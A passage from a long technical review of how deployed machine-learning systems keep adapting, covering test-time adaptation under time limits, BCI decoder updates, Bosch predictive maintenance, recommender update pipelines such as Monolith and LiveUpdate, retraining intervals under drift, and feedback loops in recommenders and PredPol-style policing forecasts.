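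*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises RDumb for the sharp drop in accuracy after every reset, and argues that one fixed interval may not suit every case. Its alternative matches RDumb without an interval to choose. Average accuracy understates the problem with these drops, since a driving system that loses its adaptation to fog while still in fog is unsafe for those 200 batches. The concern about the interval is also fair, because Press and colleagues tuned it on one benchmark, though their results changed little between 500 and 2,000 batches, which suggests that a rough choice will do.

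### When the data does not wait

All the accuracies above come from tests in which each batch waits until the model has finished learning from the previous one. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) instead supplied images as fast as the frozen model could process them. A method that takes k times as long adapts to only one batch in k, and the most recently adapted version of the model handles the rest.

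Tent took three times as long as the frozen model, as is usual when a method adds a backward pass. MEMO, which creates several altered copies of each image, took 54 times as long. DDA, which uses an image generator to repair each image before classifying it, took 810 times as long.

The time limit reversed the ranking of the three updating methods on the most heavily damaged images. When the data waited for each method to finish updating, SAR, a 2023 method, had the lowest error at 56.2%, followed by Tent at 57.3% and SHOT, a 2020 method simpler than SAR, at 59.9%. When the data did not wait, SHOT had the lowest error at 59.1%, followed by Tent at 61.6% and SAR at 63.4%. All three still had much lower error than the frozen model, at 82.0%.

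That margin is partly due to a generous rule. Sreeram and colleagues point out that the test provides, without penalty, a second copy of the model to make predictions while the first is updating. A small device may not have room for both. The test also measures time in multiples of the model's own speed, so it cannot represent a camera with a fixed frame rate. And because it rounds up, a method that takes 101 milliseconds on a 100-millisecond stream receives the same penalty as one that takes 200.

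*Tempora* replaces these rules with limits in milliseconds and three situations. In the first, batches arrive on a fixed schedule and the device loses any it cannot get to in time. In the second, a user sends each request as soon as the previous answer arrives, and answers lose value the longer they take. Tent looks better at first here because it updates after answering, but the update delays the next answer. The third sets a total budget for adaptation, as for a drone that must finish inspecting a field before its battery runs out. Once the method has used up its budget, the model stays frozen.

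Sreeram and colleagues ran nine methods through 16 versions of these situations on 15 kinds of image damage. CMF, the method that won most often without time limits, lost in 211 of the 240 comparisons, and no other method won consistently. The ranking also shifted in their wider tests, more than 750 in all, which covered other networks, datasets and hardware.

For a fixed schedule, the measure is simple:

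useful accuracy = share of batches answered × accuracy on those batches

A method that processes only half the batches needs twice the frozen model's accuracy on those batches to get as many images right overall. Suppose the frozen ResNet-50 takes 20 milliseconds per batch and Tent takes 60. If a batch arrives every 20 milliseconds, Tent processes a third of them. Even at the 42.7% accuracy that Alfarra and colleagues measured for it without a time limit, Tent would get only 14% of all images right, against 18% for the frozen model. Tent would match the frozen model if a batch arrived about every 25 milliseconds, and would reach the full 42.7% at one every 60 milliseconds. Recomputing only μ and σ takes almost no extra time and reaches 33%, so Tent would beat that method only if batches arrived at least 47 milliseconds apart.

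Batches also take time to fill. A device with one camera running at 30 frames a second needs about two seconds to collect 64 images. This delay doesn't matter for software sorting last month's photos, but a vehicle can't wait two seconds to recognise a pedestrian.

### Brain-signal decoders that price the decision

A brain-computer interface can let a person control a device by imagining a movement. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and a decoder infers the imagined movement. The recordings change from day to day as the cap shifts, the gel dries and the person's concentration varies. The wearer can supply labels by imagining a movement on cue, but this is tedious, and the device does nothing useful in the meantime.

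Musienko (2026), in *When Should Deployed BCI Decoders Adapt?*, treats adaptation as a purchase. The main network, trained on the person's first session, stays frozen and turns each recording into a list of numbers. The system can then use the original decoder unchanged, fit a small new classifier to those numbers, or add a correction that rescales and rotates them first. Retraining the whole network is possible but is not part of the default. Each option gets a score:

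U = accuracy − 0.02 × (seconds of fitting) − 0.05 × (labelled trials / 80)

Pittorino and Roveri distinguish between the resources needed to run a model and those needed to change it. The distinction can be quantified by treating one percentage point of accuracy as equal to half a second of fitting or 16 labelled trials. A session of 40 trials then has to raise accuracy by 2.5 points to be worthwhile.

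The small classifier describes each imagined movement by an average and a spread, and each labelled trial updates the average. The result is the same whether trials arrive one by one or all together, so new trials do not erase old ones as gradient training can. The wearer's data stays in this classifier, so deleting the classifier returns the decoder to its earlier state.

To test recovery, Musienko mixed the signals of different electrodes, as if gel had formed a bridge between them or the cap had slipped. These were the results on nine people with 40 labelled trials:

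| Method | Accuracy | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | 52.3% | None |
| Small classifier on the frozen network | 55.0% | 0.003 s |
| Retraining the whole network | 51.2% | 0.061 s |
| Adjustment without labels | 47.2% | 0.004 s |

These people were choosing between two movements, so the frozen decoder was barely better than chance, and the small classifier was only slightly better. The formula subtracts 2.5 points for the labels from the classifier's gain of 2.7, leaving a net gain of 0.2 points. Across five network designs and 31 people from three datasets, the average gain was larger, at 4.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 7.3. The lower end of that interval is just enough to offset the 2.5 points for the labels.

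Musienko stresses that the small classifier fits about 23 times faster than retraining, but under the formula's time penalty that speed adds about a tenth of a percentage point to its score. Retraining did worse here because 40 trials were too few to improve a whole network, and it lost accuracy even without the time penalty. On a wearable's chip a hundred times slower, retraining would take six seconds and lose 12 points to the penalty, which would make speed a serious argument for the small classifier.

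The rule for deciding when to adapt measures the distance between the average of the recent recordings, as the frozen network represents them, and the average from the first session, relative to the normal spread of the data. Musienko first set the threshold to maximise U, and the system adapted for all nine people in one dataset and 56% of people in another on days without added interference. The revised rule adapts only if the distance exceeds 90% of the distances seen in other people's ordinary sessions, which cut the 56% to 11%.

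The case against the first rule is weaker than Musienko suggests. On those ordinary days, the small classifier raised average accuracy by 5.6 points in the first dataset and 3.0 in the second, both more than the 2.5-point penalty for 40 labels. Musienko replies that the gains came from roughly half of the people. In two further checks on the first dataset, with 20 labels each, the frozen decoder was 73.5% and 76.1% accurate, and the small classifier did not reliably improve on it. The distance measure cannot predict who will benefit, so the revised rule prevents wasted effort but also misses some real gains.

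Under heavy interference, the revised rule scored about the same as always adapting. Musienko's company distributes the system, and the study openly reports its weak points. In the same test, an older method that uses the raw signals instead of the frozen network reached 60.9%, higher than any classifier built on that network. Adapting the last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded.

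### Maintenance across 25 products at Bosch

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings to estimate when a machine needs attention. Servicing too early wastes working parts, and servicing too late causes breakdowns and scrap. The readings change whenever a factory starts making a new product, and it often keeps making the older ones too. A model that adapts well to the new product but forgets the old ones will therefore mistime servicing on lines that were running smoothly.

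Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem with Bosch data on 25 product configurations over five years. The study paired continual learning, which updates one model while protecting what it learned before, with robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up across a range of conditions and not just the expected one. It compared the result with several alternatives:

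- Fine-tuning on the new product's data does nothing to protect the old products.
- Domain adaptation tries to make data from old and new products look alike to the model, so that one set of rules can serve both.
- Online learning updates the model continuously.
- Configuration-specific models give each product its own model. Nothing is forgotten, but each model has only one product's data to learn from.

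Compared with these baselines, continual learning predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%. This reduction is not directly comparable with the numerically smaller gains in the brain-signal study, which were in accuracy.

The baselines listed above don't include retraining on all the data collected so far. Feuerriegel describes this as often infeasible because industrial machines produce too much data. If each configuration brings the same amount of data, retraining from scratch at each of 25 launches means processing 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 portions, compared with 25 for training only on the new data. That takes 13 times as much compute, and the factory also has to store all the data. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), a related Bosch study that Feuerriegel co-wrote, also cites data-governance rules and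 the limits of existing computer systems. The Bosch result therefore shows that continual learning beats the feasible alternatives, but not how much accuracy a factory gives up by not retraining on its full history.

Janetzky and colleagues found a way to recover some of that history from the model itself. An earlier version, *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024), explains the method. Training tends to leave a network's weights θ close to a weighted sum of its gradients at the training examples:

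θ ≈ Σ λᵢ·∇f(xᵢ)

Here f is the network's output, the xᵢ are the examples and the λᵢ are their coefficients in the sum. When a new product arrives, the method starts from random inputs and adjusts them until the sum matches the network's saved weights. The adjusted inputs resemble the old training data, and the factory trains on a mixture of them and the new data. The method improved results on public image collections and on measurements from a Bosch precision-machining process. Rebuilding data this way could leak private information if the model was trained on data from patients or phone users.

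### Where adapting beat a frozen or reset model

Adaptation helped most clearly where the frozen model had broken down, as with ResNet-50 at 18% accuracy and brain-signal decoders under heavy interference. Decoders that were still about 75% accurate did not reliably improve with 20 more labels. How much a model could safely learn depended on the quality of the feedback. Without labels, methods that changed a few parameters for a short time did well, but most methods that kept adapting indefinitely collapsed. With 40 labels, a small classifier outperformed the frozen decoder, but retraining the whole network lowered performance.

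Resetting a model to its original state works for weather because fog is temporary, so the model can discard what it learned about it. At Bosch, a reset would erase what the model has since learned about new products that the factory is still making. Whether the change is temporary explains why forgetting helped with weather but was the main problem at Bosch better than any difference between images and sensor readings does.

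Factory inspection systems do not always need retraining when a new product is introduced. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) examined systems that spot defects by comparing an item with its product's normal appearance. A new product usually doesn't change how the older ones look, so an engineer can keep their detectors fixed and add one for the new product. Further training helped in some comparisons, for example when a single model had to serve all products. But one method at first gained accuracy on older products and later lost it, and a method that replayed synthetic versions of past images was less accurate.

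Cutting the stored reference examples for 15 products from 196 to 13 per product saved only 8.43 MB, while the network itself takes up 343 MB, and it made the system much worse at locating defects. A factory that can keep its reference images in so little space has little reason to accept forgetting, but Bosch's continuous sensor streams are too large to keep.

The experiments assumed that each older product's appearance stays the same. If a supplier changes the finish on a part, its detector will start to reject good items, and an update becomes worthwhile for that product alone, provided someone notices the change. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for updating such detectors, warns that continually updated inspection systems can accumulate errors if nobody closely monitors changes in production.

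## Video and advertising recommenders updated within minutes

Short-video apps have good reason to update their recommenders often. New videos arrive all day and a user's interests can change within a session, whereas a factory can leave its inspection model alone for as long as its products look the same. The app also gets its labels with almost no extra work, since every watch, skip and like shows how a recommendation turned out. The obstacle is the size of the models, which can make it slow just to copy new parameters to the machines that use them.

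### Two parts on two sets of machines

A recommendation model estimates how likely a user is to watch a video or click an advertisement, and the app shows the items with the highest scores. Most of the inputs are IDs for things such as users, videos and advertisers. An embedding table holds one row for each ID, and each row is a list of numbers, called an embedding, that training adjusts. To score a video, the model looks up the rows for the user and the video and feeds them into a neural network, along with other inputs such as the user's age. Engineers call this network the dense part because every request uses all of it but only a few rows of the tables.

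Nearly all the parameters are in the tables. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou with over 100 trillion parameters, which take up more than 200 terabytes (TB).

Training and serving need different hardware. Training machines process huge logs of user actions, so they use many graphics processors (GPUs) joined by very fast links. Serving machines have to answer each request in milliseconds, even under heavy load, and they keep most of the tables in cheaper ordinary memory. At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, 99% of serving requests have to finish in under 20 milliseconds. Large companies therefore usually run two separate clusters. Updates have to cross the network between them, and the serving machines use old parameters until the new ones arrive.

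### Monolith and the value of a shorter interval

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, described a ByteDance system that trains on users' actions as they come in:

1. The app logs each action, such as a click or a like, and the serving machines log the inputs behind each recommendation.
2. A program called the joiner matches the two logs by request number to make labelled examples. Someone may buy an item days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps unmatched inputs on disk.
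3. Training machines read the examples as they arrive and update their own copy of the parameters.
4. About once a minute, the training machines send the serving machines only the rows that have changed since the last transfer. The dense part, which changes much more slowly, follows once a day when traffic is lowest.

The serving machines combine rows that are a minute old with a network that may be a day old. Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss from the mismatch.

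The joiner's training data also has a statistical bias. Users ignore most of what they see, so the system discards many of the ignored items so that they don't vastly outnumber the clicks. If it keeps a tenth of the ignored items, the odds of a click in the training data are ten times too high, and the serving machines have to divide the predicted odds by ten.

Sending only the changed rows makes the transfer small. Liu and colleagues suppose that 100,000 rows change in a minute and that each holds 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes, which makes the update about 400 megabytes (MB) a minute. A 100-gigabit link can carry that in about 0.03 seconds. Sending a complete 5 TB model over the same link would take almost seven minutes, and the serving machines would need room for two copies while it arrived.

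To measure what frequent updates are worth, Liu and colleagues used seven days of public click data from Criteo, an advertising company. They trained a model on the first five days, then split the last two days into 10, 50 or 100 pieces. The model predicted the clicks in each piece before training on it. A batch-trained model made the same predictions without learning from the new data. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100:

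| Update interval | Online training | Batch training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Updating every five hours gave about two-thirds of the gain from updating every half hour. The parameters in use are half an interval old on average, so going from five hours to one hour made them two hours fresher and added 0.12, while going from one hour to 30 minutes made them 15 minutes fresher and added 0.02. Each hour of age therefore lowered the result by 0.06 to 0.08. If that rate held down to zero age, the result would be about 79.82, so updating every minute would add only about 0.02 to the half-hour result.

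Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but this test gives little reason to update more often than every half hour. Video apps may be different, because a model has no trained row for a video posted after the last update. Yu and colleagues cite industry research in which delays of more than five minutes measurably reduced engagement.

ByteDance then compared online and batch training on live traffic for one of its advertising models. Over seven days, online training raised AUC by between 14.0% and 18.1%. A 14% rise would take a model's AUC from 70 to about 80, more than 25 times the gain on the Criteo data. Liu and colleagues report only the percentages, not the AUC values, so the batch model may have been weak or very out of date.

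To save compute, the company also backs up the training parameters only once a day, so a machine that fails can lose a day of learning. With 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one fails about every ten days. If the app has 15 million daily users, each failure erases one day's feedback from about 15,000 of them. Liu and colleagues found that these losses had almost no effect on accuracy.

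Monolith gives every ID its own row, whereas many older systems made IDs share rows to save memory. Separate rows improved accuracy, but they also make each user's row a record of one person's behaviour. The system deletes rows that have been inactive for a set time, which removes the most direct trace of a person who leaves. The dense part is trained on everyone's data and keeps whatever it learned from that person.

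Similar systems are now common. *CS3* (2026) reports that the cycle from showing an item to updating the serving machines, including the wait for users to respond, typically finishes within an hour and often takes about 30 minutes. Some parts of a recommender still update more slowly. *Memory Layer* (2026) describes a recommender that picks up new items in about five minutes but refreshes the rest, hundreds of millions of them, from a table that is several hours out of date.

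### LiveUpdate and training on the serving machines

Monolith's 400 MB figure depends on only a few rows changing. In a ByteDance production system that Yu and colleagues measured, more than 10% of the embedding parameters changed within ten minutes. For a 200 TB model, 10% is 20 TB, so ten minutes of changes would take about 27 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit link. QuickUpdate, an earlier system, sends only the largest 5% or 10% of changes, but sending 5% of the model would still take over 13 minutes.

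Yu and colleagues built a system called LiveUpdate that trains on the serving machines, so most updates don't have to cross the network between clusters. The ordinary processors (CPUs) in ByteDance's serving machines were never more than about 20% busy. The updates were also repetitive. In two example tables with 16 numbers per row, three to six patterns of change accounted for 80% of the variation. LiveUpdate therefore stores the change to a table W as the product of two smaller tables:

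ΔW = A·B

B contains k patterns that all rows share, and each row of A gives the amount of each pattern to add to the matching row of W. With k = 3, each row's correction takes three numbers instead of 16. Engineers also use this method, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), to fine-tune language models.

Each serving machine stores about ten minutes of its own requests and users' responses, or 40 to 50 gigabytes. A background process trains A and B on samples of this data while W stays frozen. When a request involves a recently updated ID, the machine adds the correction to the stored row. The machines regularly share their changes to A, and if two of them have changed the same row, they keep the change from the machine with the higher number. Once an hour, a full update from the training cluster replaces the accumulated corrections.

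Because its window is ten minutes, LiveUpdate can learn from a skip or a click, but a purchase two days later reaches the model only through the training cluster. The design also stores a short log of users' behaviour on every serving machine, including those that previously only answered requests.

Yu and colleagues compared methods on two public advertising datasets and on ByteDance data, updating every ten minutes for an hour. The table gives the difference in AUC, in percent, from a system that sends all changed parameters:

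| Method | Avazu | Criteo | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | −0.19 | −2.24 | −1.29 |
| QuickUpdate, largest 10% of changes | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| LiveUpdate, 2% extra memory | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| LiveUpdate, 4% extra memory | +0.13 | +0.24 | +0.14 |

Updating the model at all mattered much more than how it was updated. On the ByteDance data, the version with 2% extra memory beat the frozen model by 1.41% and change-only transfer by 0.12%. Yu and colleagues argue that such small gains are worth millions of dollars, but they did not measure revenue. They converted their AUC results into revenue using rates from earlier industry studies, one of them by ByteDance.

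Surprisingly, LiveUpdate's approximate update beats the full set of changes. Transfer delay doesn't explain this, since LiveUpdate was also ahead for most of a two-hour test that ignored transfer time. Its lead shrank from about the 45th minute as errors built up, then widened again after the hourly full update, so LiveUpdate still needs the training cluster and a full transfer every hour. Transferring a 200 TB model over a single 100-gigabit link would take more than four hours, so a company would need many links in parallel or a smaller model.

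With updates every five minutes, LiveUpdate spent three to five minutes of each hour on training. On one dataset, sending all the changes took more than 60 minutes for each hour of updates, so that method could not keep up. QuickUpdate took up to twice as long as LiveUpdate. These figures compare training time with transfer time, which use different resources, but they show which methods can keep to the schedule.

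To save memory, LiveUpdate adjusts k as the data changes and keeps corrections only for IDs that come up often. The most popular 10% of IDs account for 93.8% of lookups, so the average user loses little. But niche videos and infrequent users get no correction between hourly updates, and their loss would barely change the average AUC.

### Tail latency while the model trains

Training on a machine that is also serving requests can slow its responses. When Yu and colleagues ran both jobs together without precautions, P99 latency, the time within which 99% of requests are answered, more than doubled. The processors had time to spare, but the jobs competed for memory. Training kept pushing the rows that serving needed out of the cache, a small, fast store where a processor keeps recently used data.

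LiveUpdate runs training and serving on different groups of processor cores, each with its own cache. It checks P99 before each training cycle. If P99 reaches 10 milliseconds, it moves one group of cores from training to serving, and if P99 falls to 6 milliseconds, it moves one back. Training also reuses rows that the serving job has already fetched. With both measures, P99 was almost the same as with no training. But training slows down when traffic is heaviest, which may be when users' behaviour is changing fastest.

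Yu and colleagues got these results on eight machines set up to imitate a production cluster, with the public datasets artificially enlarged to 50 TB. They also measured 16 machines and simulated up to 48, where training time stayed under ten minutes. The accuracy tests replayed recorded data, so they don't show how users would respond to the recommendations.

A recommender can also react quickly without changing any parameters. Garcia and Clayton (2026), in *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation*, distinguish updating a model from updating its data. In their system, a new rating changes the stored list of a user's preferences, and a fixed formula turns that list into an embedding. The new rating affected recommendations within about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 200 milliseconds for a method that updated its parameters. The fixed formula started with a lower error,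 but the updating method had the lower error after about 12 of 30 batches of ratings and finished at 0.809, against 0.818 for the fixed formula.

### The best interval between updates

Suppose each update costs c dollars and the company updates every T hours, so it spends c/T an hour on updates. Staleness costs nothing just after an update, and the hourly loss then grows at a steady rate a. After t hours the company is losing a·t dollars an hour, which averages aT/2 over the whole interval. The total cost per hour is

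C(T) = c/T + aT/2

The cost is lowest where the slope, −c/T² + a/2, is zero:

T = √(2c/a)

If an update costs $50 and the hourly loss from staleness grows by $4 for each hour since the last update, the best interval is √(2 × 50 / 4) = 5 hours. The company then spends $10 an hour on updates and loses $10 an hour to staleness. Halving or doubling the interval raises the total from $20 to $25 an hour. Updating every five minutes would cost about $600 an hour, and would be the best choice only if an update cost about 1.4 cents.

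A delay of L hours between collecting the data and using the new model adds aL to the hourly cost. With these figures, a 26-minute transfer adds about $1.75 an hour. The delay doesn't change the best interval T, because it adds the same cost for every T.

The formula assumes that c is the same for every interval, which is often wrong. A system that trains on a stream processes each example once, however often it publishes the results, so c should include only the publishing. LiveUpdate's training time hardly depends on how often it updates, and in that case the shortest practical interval is best. When a system transfers only the rows that changed, a longer interval saves less than the formula predicts if more rows change in that time.

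The steady growth in losses is also only an approximation, which fits the Criteo results between 30 minutes and five hours. Over the two test days, the batch model was about a day old on average. The same line would put it at least 1.4 below the best possible AUC, but it was only about 0.4 below. Where losses level off like this, the formula overstates the harm of long intervals between updates.

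### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Losses can also jump. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated streams of 10,000 examples whose correct answers changed halfway through, with 5, 10 or 20 retrains allowed. In one set of runs, the model stayed frozen between retrains, with this average accuracy after the change:

| When the model retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring changes |
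|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When the error rate passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test detected a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did better than the two methods designed to react to change, whether the change was sudden or gradual. The threshold often reacted to random noise. When retraining was quick, it used an average of 11.7 retrains before the change and none after it. The statistical test often missed gradual change because the error rate never rose sharply enough. When the correct answers switched back and forth, the reactive methods did slightly better than the fixed schedule, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

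Slow retraining can also make a system miss scheduled updates. Dasari allowed only one retrain at a time, so when retrains took 520 steps but were scheduled every 500, the system skipped every other one. A company that uses the formula has to check that the formula's interval is longer than an update takes.

When the model also learned from every example, its accuracy after the change was about 77% with every retraining schedule, and also with no retraining. This is good evidence for online learning where labels arrive immediately, as they do when someone skips a video. But Dasari's model was simple and linear, and labels in the simulation arrived without delay, whereas an advertiser may wait days for a sale.

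Beytur, de Veciana and colleagues prove in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* that the best training policy under sudden drift depends on how long each new state of the world tends to last. If a state becomes more likely to end soon the longer it has lasted, it is best to train at full power straight after each change and stop when the budget runs out. If states that have already lasted a long time tend to last even longer, it is best to wait before training, to avoid spending the budget on changes that pass quickly. In one calculated example, training straight after the change cut the average loss by up to 71.8% compared with spending at a constant rate.

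The two findings are compatible because Beytur and colleagues assume that the developer learns of each change almost immediately, whereas Dasari's detectors had to infer changes from noisy errors and did so badly. A fixed schedule is sensible for a company that can't reliably detect change, but wasteful if the company knows when its market changed, for example because it has just launched in a new country.

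### Whether fast updating narrows what users see

The formula counts money lost to old parameters, but a recommender also creates a feedback loop, as police patrol forecasts do, because it gets reactions only to items it has shown. Critics worry that each user will see a narrower range of topics, or that different users will see the same popular items. One can happen without the other. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites research in which traditional algorithms made users more alike without much narrowing each user's consumption.

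*TransAct* (2023) describes a live test at Pinterest of a model that takes each user's 100 most recent actions as input. Users saved 11% more images from the home page, but the number of broad interests they saw fell by 2% to 3%. Pinterest's engineers then hid the most recent actions during training, using a random cut-off of up to 24 hours, so that the model also had to rely on older interests. This reduced the fall in diversity to 1% without reducing saves. A later version, *TransAct V2* (2025), adds users' lifelong histories, partly to make recommendations more varied.

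The fall in diversity came from giving the model faster inputs, not from updating its parameters more often. But without retraining, the gain in saves shrank over two weeks, so Pinterest retrains the model from scratch twice a week. The gain was larger after the full launch than in the test, which Pinterest's engineers attribute to a feedback loop in which better recommendations bring more saves, which then become training data. The new model needed about 65 times as much arithmetic as its predecessors, and moving it from CPUs to GPUs cut its latency from 712 milliseconds to 8.

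Audits of video apps also find that recommendations narrow. *PersonaAct* (2026) used software agents that imitated users with particular tastes. On new accounts at the Chinese video site Bilibili, the recommended videos became less varied as the agents kept watching. When the agents switched to the opposite tastes, the recommendations changed only partly. However, any personalised feed would become less varied as it learned someone's tastes, and a model with frozen parameters can produce the same effect by using the viewing history as input.

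Data from real users is more mixed. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok users, found narrow "micro-bubbles" within a session but diverse content over longer periods. As TikTok learned about each user, the videos it recommended became less popular on average, the opposite of everyone converging on the same hits. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracked the share of available video categories that users engaged with over seven days. Its measure of filter bubbles stayed stable for active users and rose for people who watched fewer than three videos a day. A week is too short to rule out slow narrowing, and the least active users may just have had fewer chances to see anything new.

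Simulations, unlike these studies, have tested whether updating the parameters more often reduces variety. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that training on data shaped by earlier recommendations made simulated users behave more alike, with no matching gain in how well the items suited them. *T-RECS* (2021) replicated the experiment and found a much larger effect when the models retrained repeatedly than when they trained once.

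Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of monthly retraining, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. Each user's consumption became less diverse over time with every recommender tested and at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero. The assumed habits of the simulated users must therefore explain at least part of the decline. For users as a group, most recommenders concentrated Amazon purchases on fewer products as users relied on recommendations more, but the change on Last.fm was small.

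A feedback loop can also hide things that users would like. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a 2022 experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For one week, the platform gave a ranking boost to videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user after one such video appeared. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

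Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The boost produced the missing data, and the next updates used it. The platform randomised the boost but not the updating, so the evidence for this explanation is what happened afterwards, such as changes in the mix of content that users received. A frozen model with the same gap in its data could not have corrected it. However, the lasting change was more screen time at night, which benefited the platform more than it benefited users who needed sleep.

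Platforms can also explore, which means deliberately showing some items whose appeal is uncertain. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) tested this for three months on one of the largest short-video platforms. The study divided the videos as well as the users, because otherwise videos discovered through one group's viewing would become available to the comparison group too, and the experiment would understate the benefit. Exploration gave new and less popular videos more exposure, and the wider selection improved users' experience over the long term.

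## Police patrol forecasts retrained on what patrols found

Police crime records depend partly on where officers were. If a forecast sends officers to a street, the offences they see there become data for the next forecast, while offences on streets they didn't visit may never be recorded. The forecast can therefore move away from the real distribution of crime even if every record is accurate. This makes it harder for police departments to find out what a forecast has missed than for a video platform, which can test its recommender by showing users something different.

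### How PredPol refreshed its map

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold the best-known software for forecasting where crime will happen. It adapted its algorithm from a model of earthquake aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the algorithm with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The software divided each police area into boxes 150 metres across and gave each box a crime rate:

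λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of past recorded crimes in the box. On average, one crime sets off θ more, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. Updating worked as follows:

1. Once an hour, the police records system sent new crime reports to the software's servers.
2. At 4 a.m. each day, the software re-estimated μ, θ and ω from the previous 365 days of records.
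3. It ranked the boxes by λ and put the top 20 on a map for each shift.
4. Officers picked up the map at roll call and patrolled the boxes when they had time.

A recorded crime can therefore raise the forecast for its box sharply for a short time, through the sum, and slightly for a year, through μ. The largest Los Angeles division in the trial had only about 5,300 boxes, so updating the forecasts every night took little computing. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of each crime, and no information about individuals.

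The method's weak point is its data. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a critic's explanation that the method suits earthquakes better than crime because "you have seismographs everywhere".

### Oakland's drug records

In *To predict and serve*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined what the algorithm does with uneven records. They chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because a national health survey gave them an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They applied the survey's rates to a simulated population with Oakland's demographics and found that estimated drug use was fairly uniform across the city. But in police records from 2010, two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

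Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Oakland's police were not using the software, so this was a simulation. The patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

That result shows the algorithm reproducing an existing bias. To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which officers recorded 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the extra records went into the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas was wider than in the run without the extra records. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city.

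Critics of the study objected that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests, and did not predict drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights data group HRDAG, Lum replied that the Oakland data included reports that had not led to an arrest. She added that the loop could start even with representative records, because extra patrols would make them unrepresentative.

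Some police departments also used PredPol to forecast drug crime, against the company's advice. The Markup's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions that reporters found on an unsecured server and identified four agencies that had used the software for drug offences.

### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day:

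1. Draw a ball at random. If it is red, the officer patrols A, and if it is black, B.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds an incident, add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise, leave the urn as it is.

The share of red balls, x, is both the forecast for A and the chance that the officer goes there tomorrow.

Suppose first that the officer finds an incident on half of all visits to either district, so patrols should split evenly. A's share of the urn settles, but at a level that depends on chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. With ten of each, A's final share falls between 29% and 71% in about 95% of runs. If the urn starts with 30 red balls for A and 10 black ones for B because officers used to patrol A more, A's final share averages 75%, and further patrols will not show that the districts are alike.

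Now suppose the officer finds an incident on 60% of visits to A and 50% of visits to B. The chance of adding a red ball on a given day is 0.6x, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.5(1 − x). Red's share of the new balls is therefore

0.6x / (0.6x + 0.5(1 − x))

When x is 50%, red's share of new balls is 54.5%, which is also A's true share of the incidents, 0.6/1.1. Once x reaches 54.5%, red's share of new balls rises to 59%. The share of new balls is always higher than x, so x keeps rising until A gets every patrol. The urn counts A's higher rate twice, because each visit to A finds more incidents and A also gets more visits. Ensign and colleagues note that A also ends up with every patrol when the rates are 10% and 11%.

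The proof concerns the very long run, which the basic urn approaches extremely slowly. Ignoring random variation, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. For A to go from 50% to 90% of the urn, the number of black balls must grow by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000. Starting with ten balls of each colour, that takes about ten million patrols.

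Forgetting old records makes the runaway much faster. PredPol used only a year of data and gave recent crimes extra weight. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. This keeps the urn small, so each new ball matters more. With this change, A reaches 90% in roughly three years of daily patrols.

### Correcting for where the officer went

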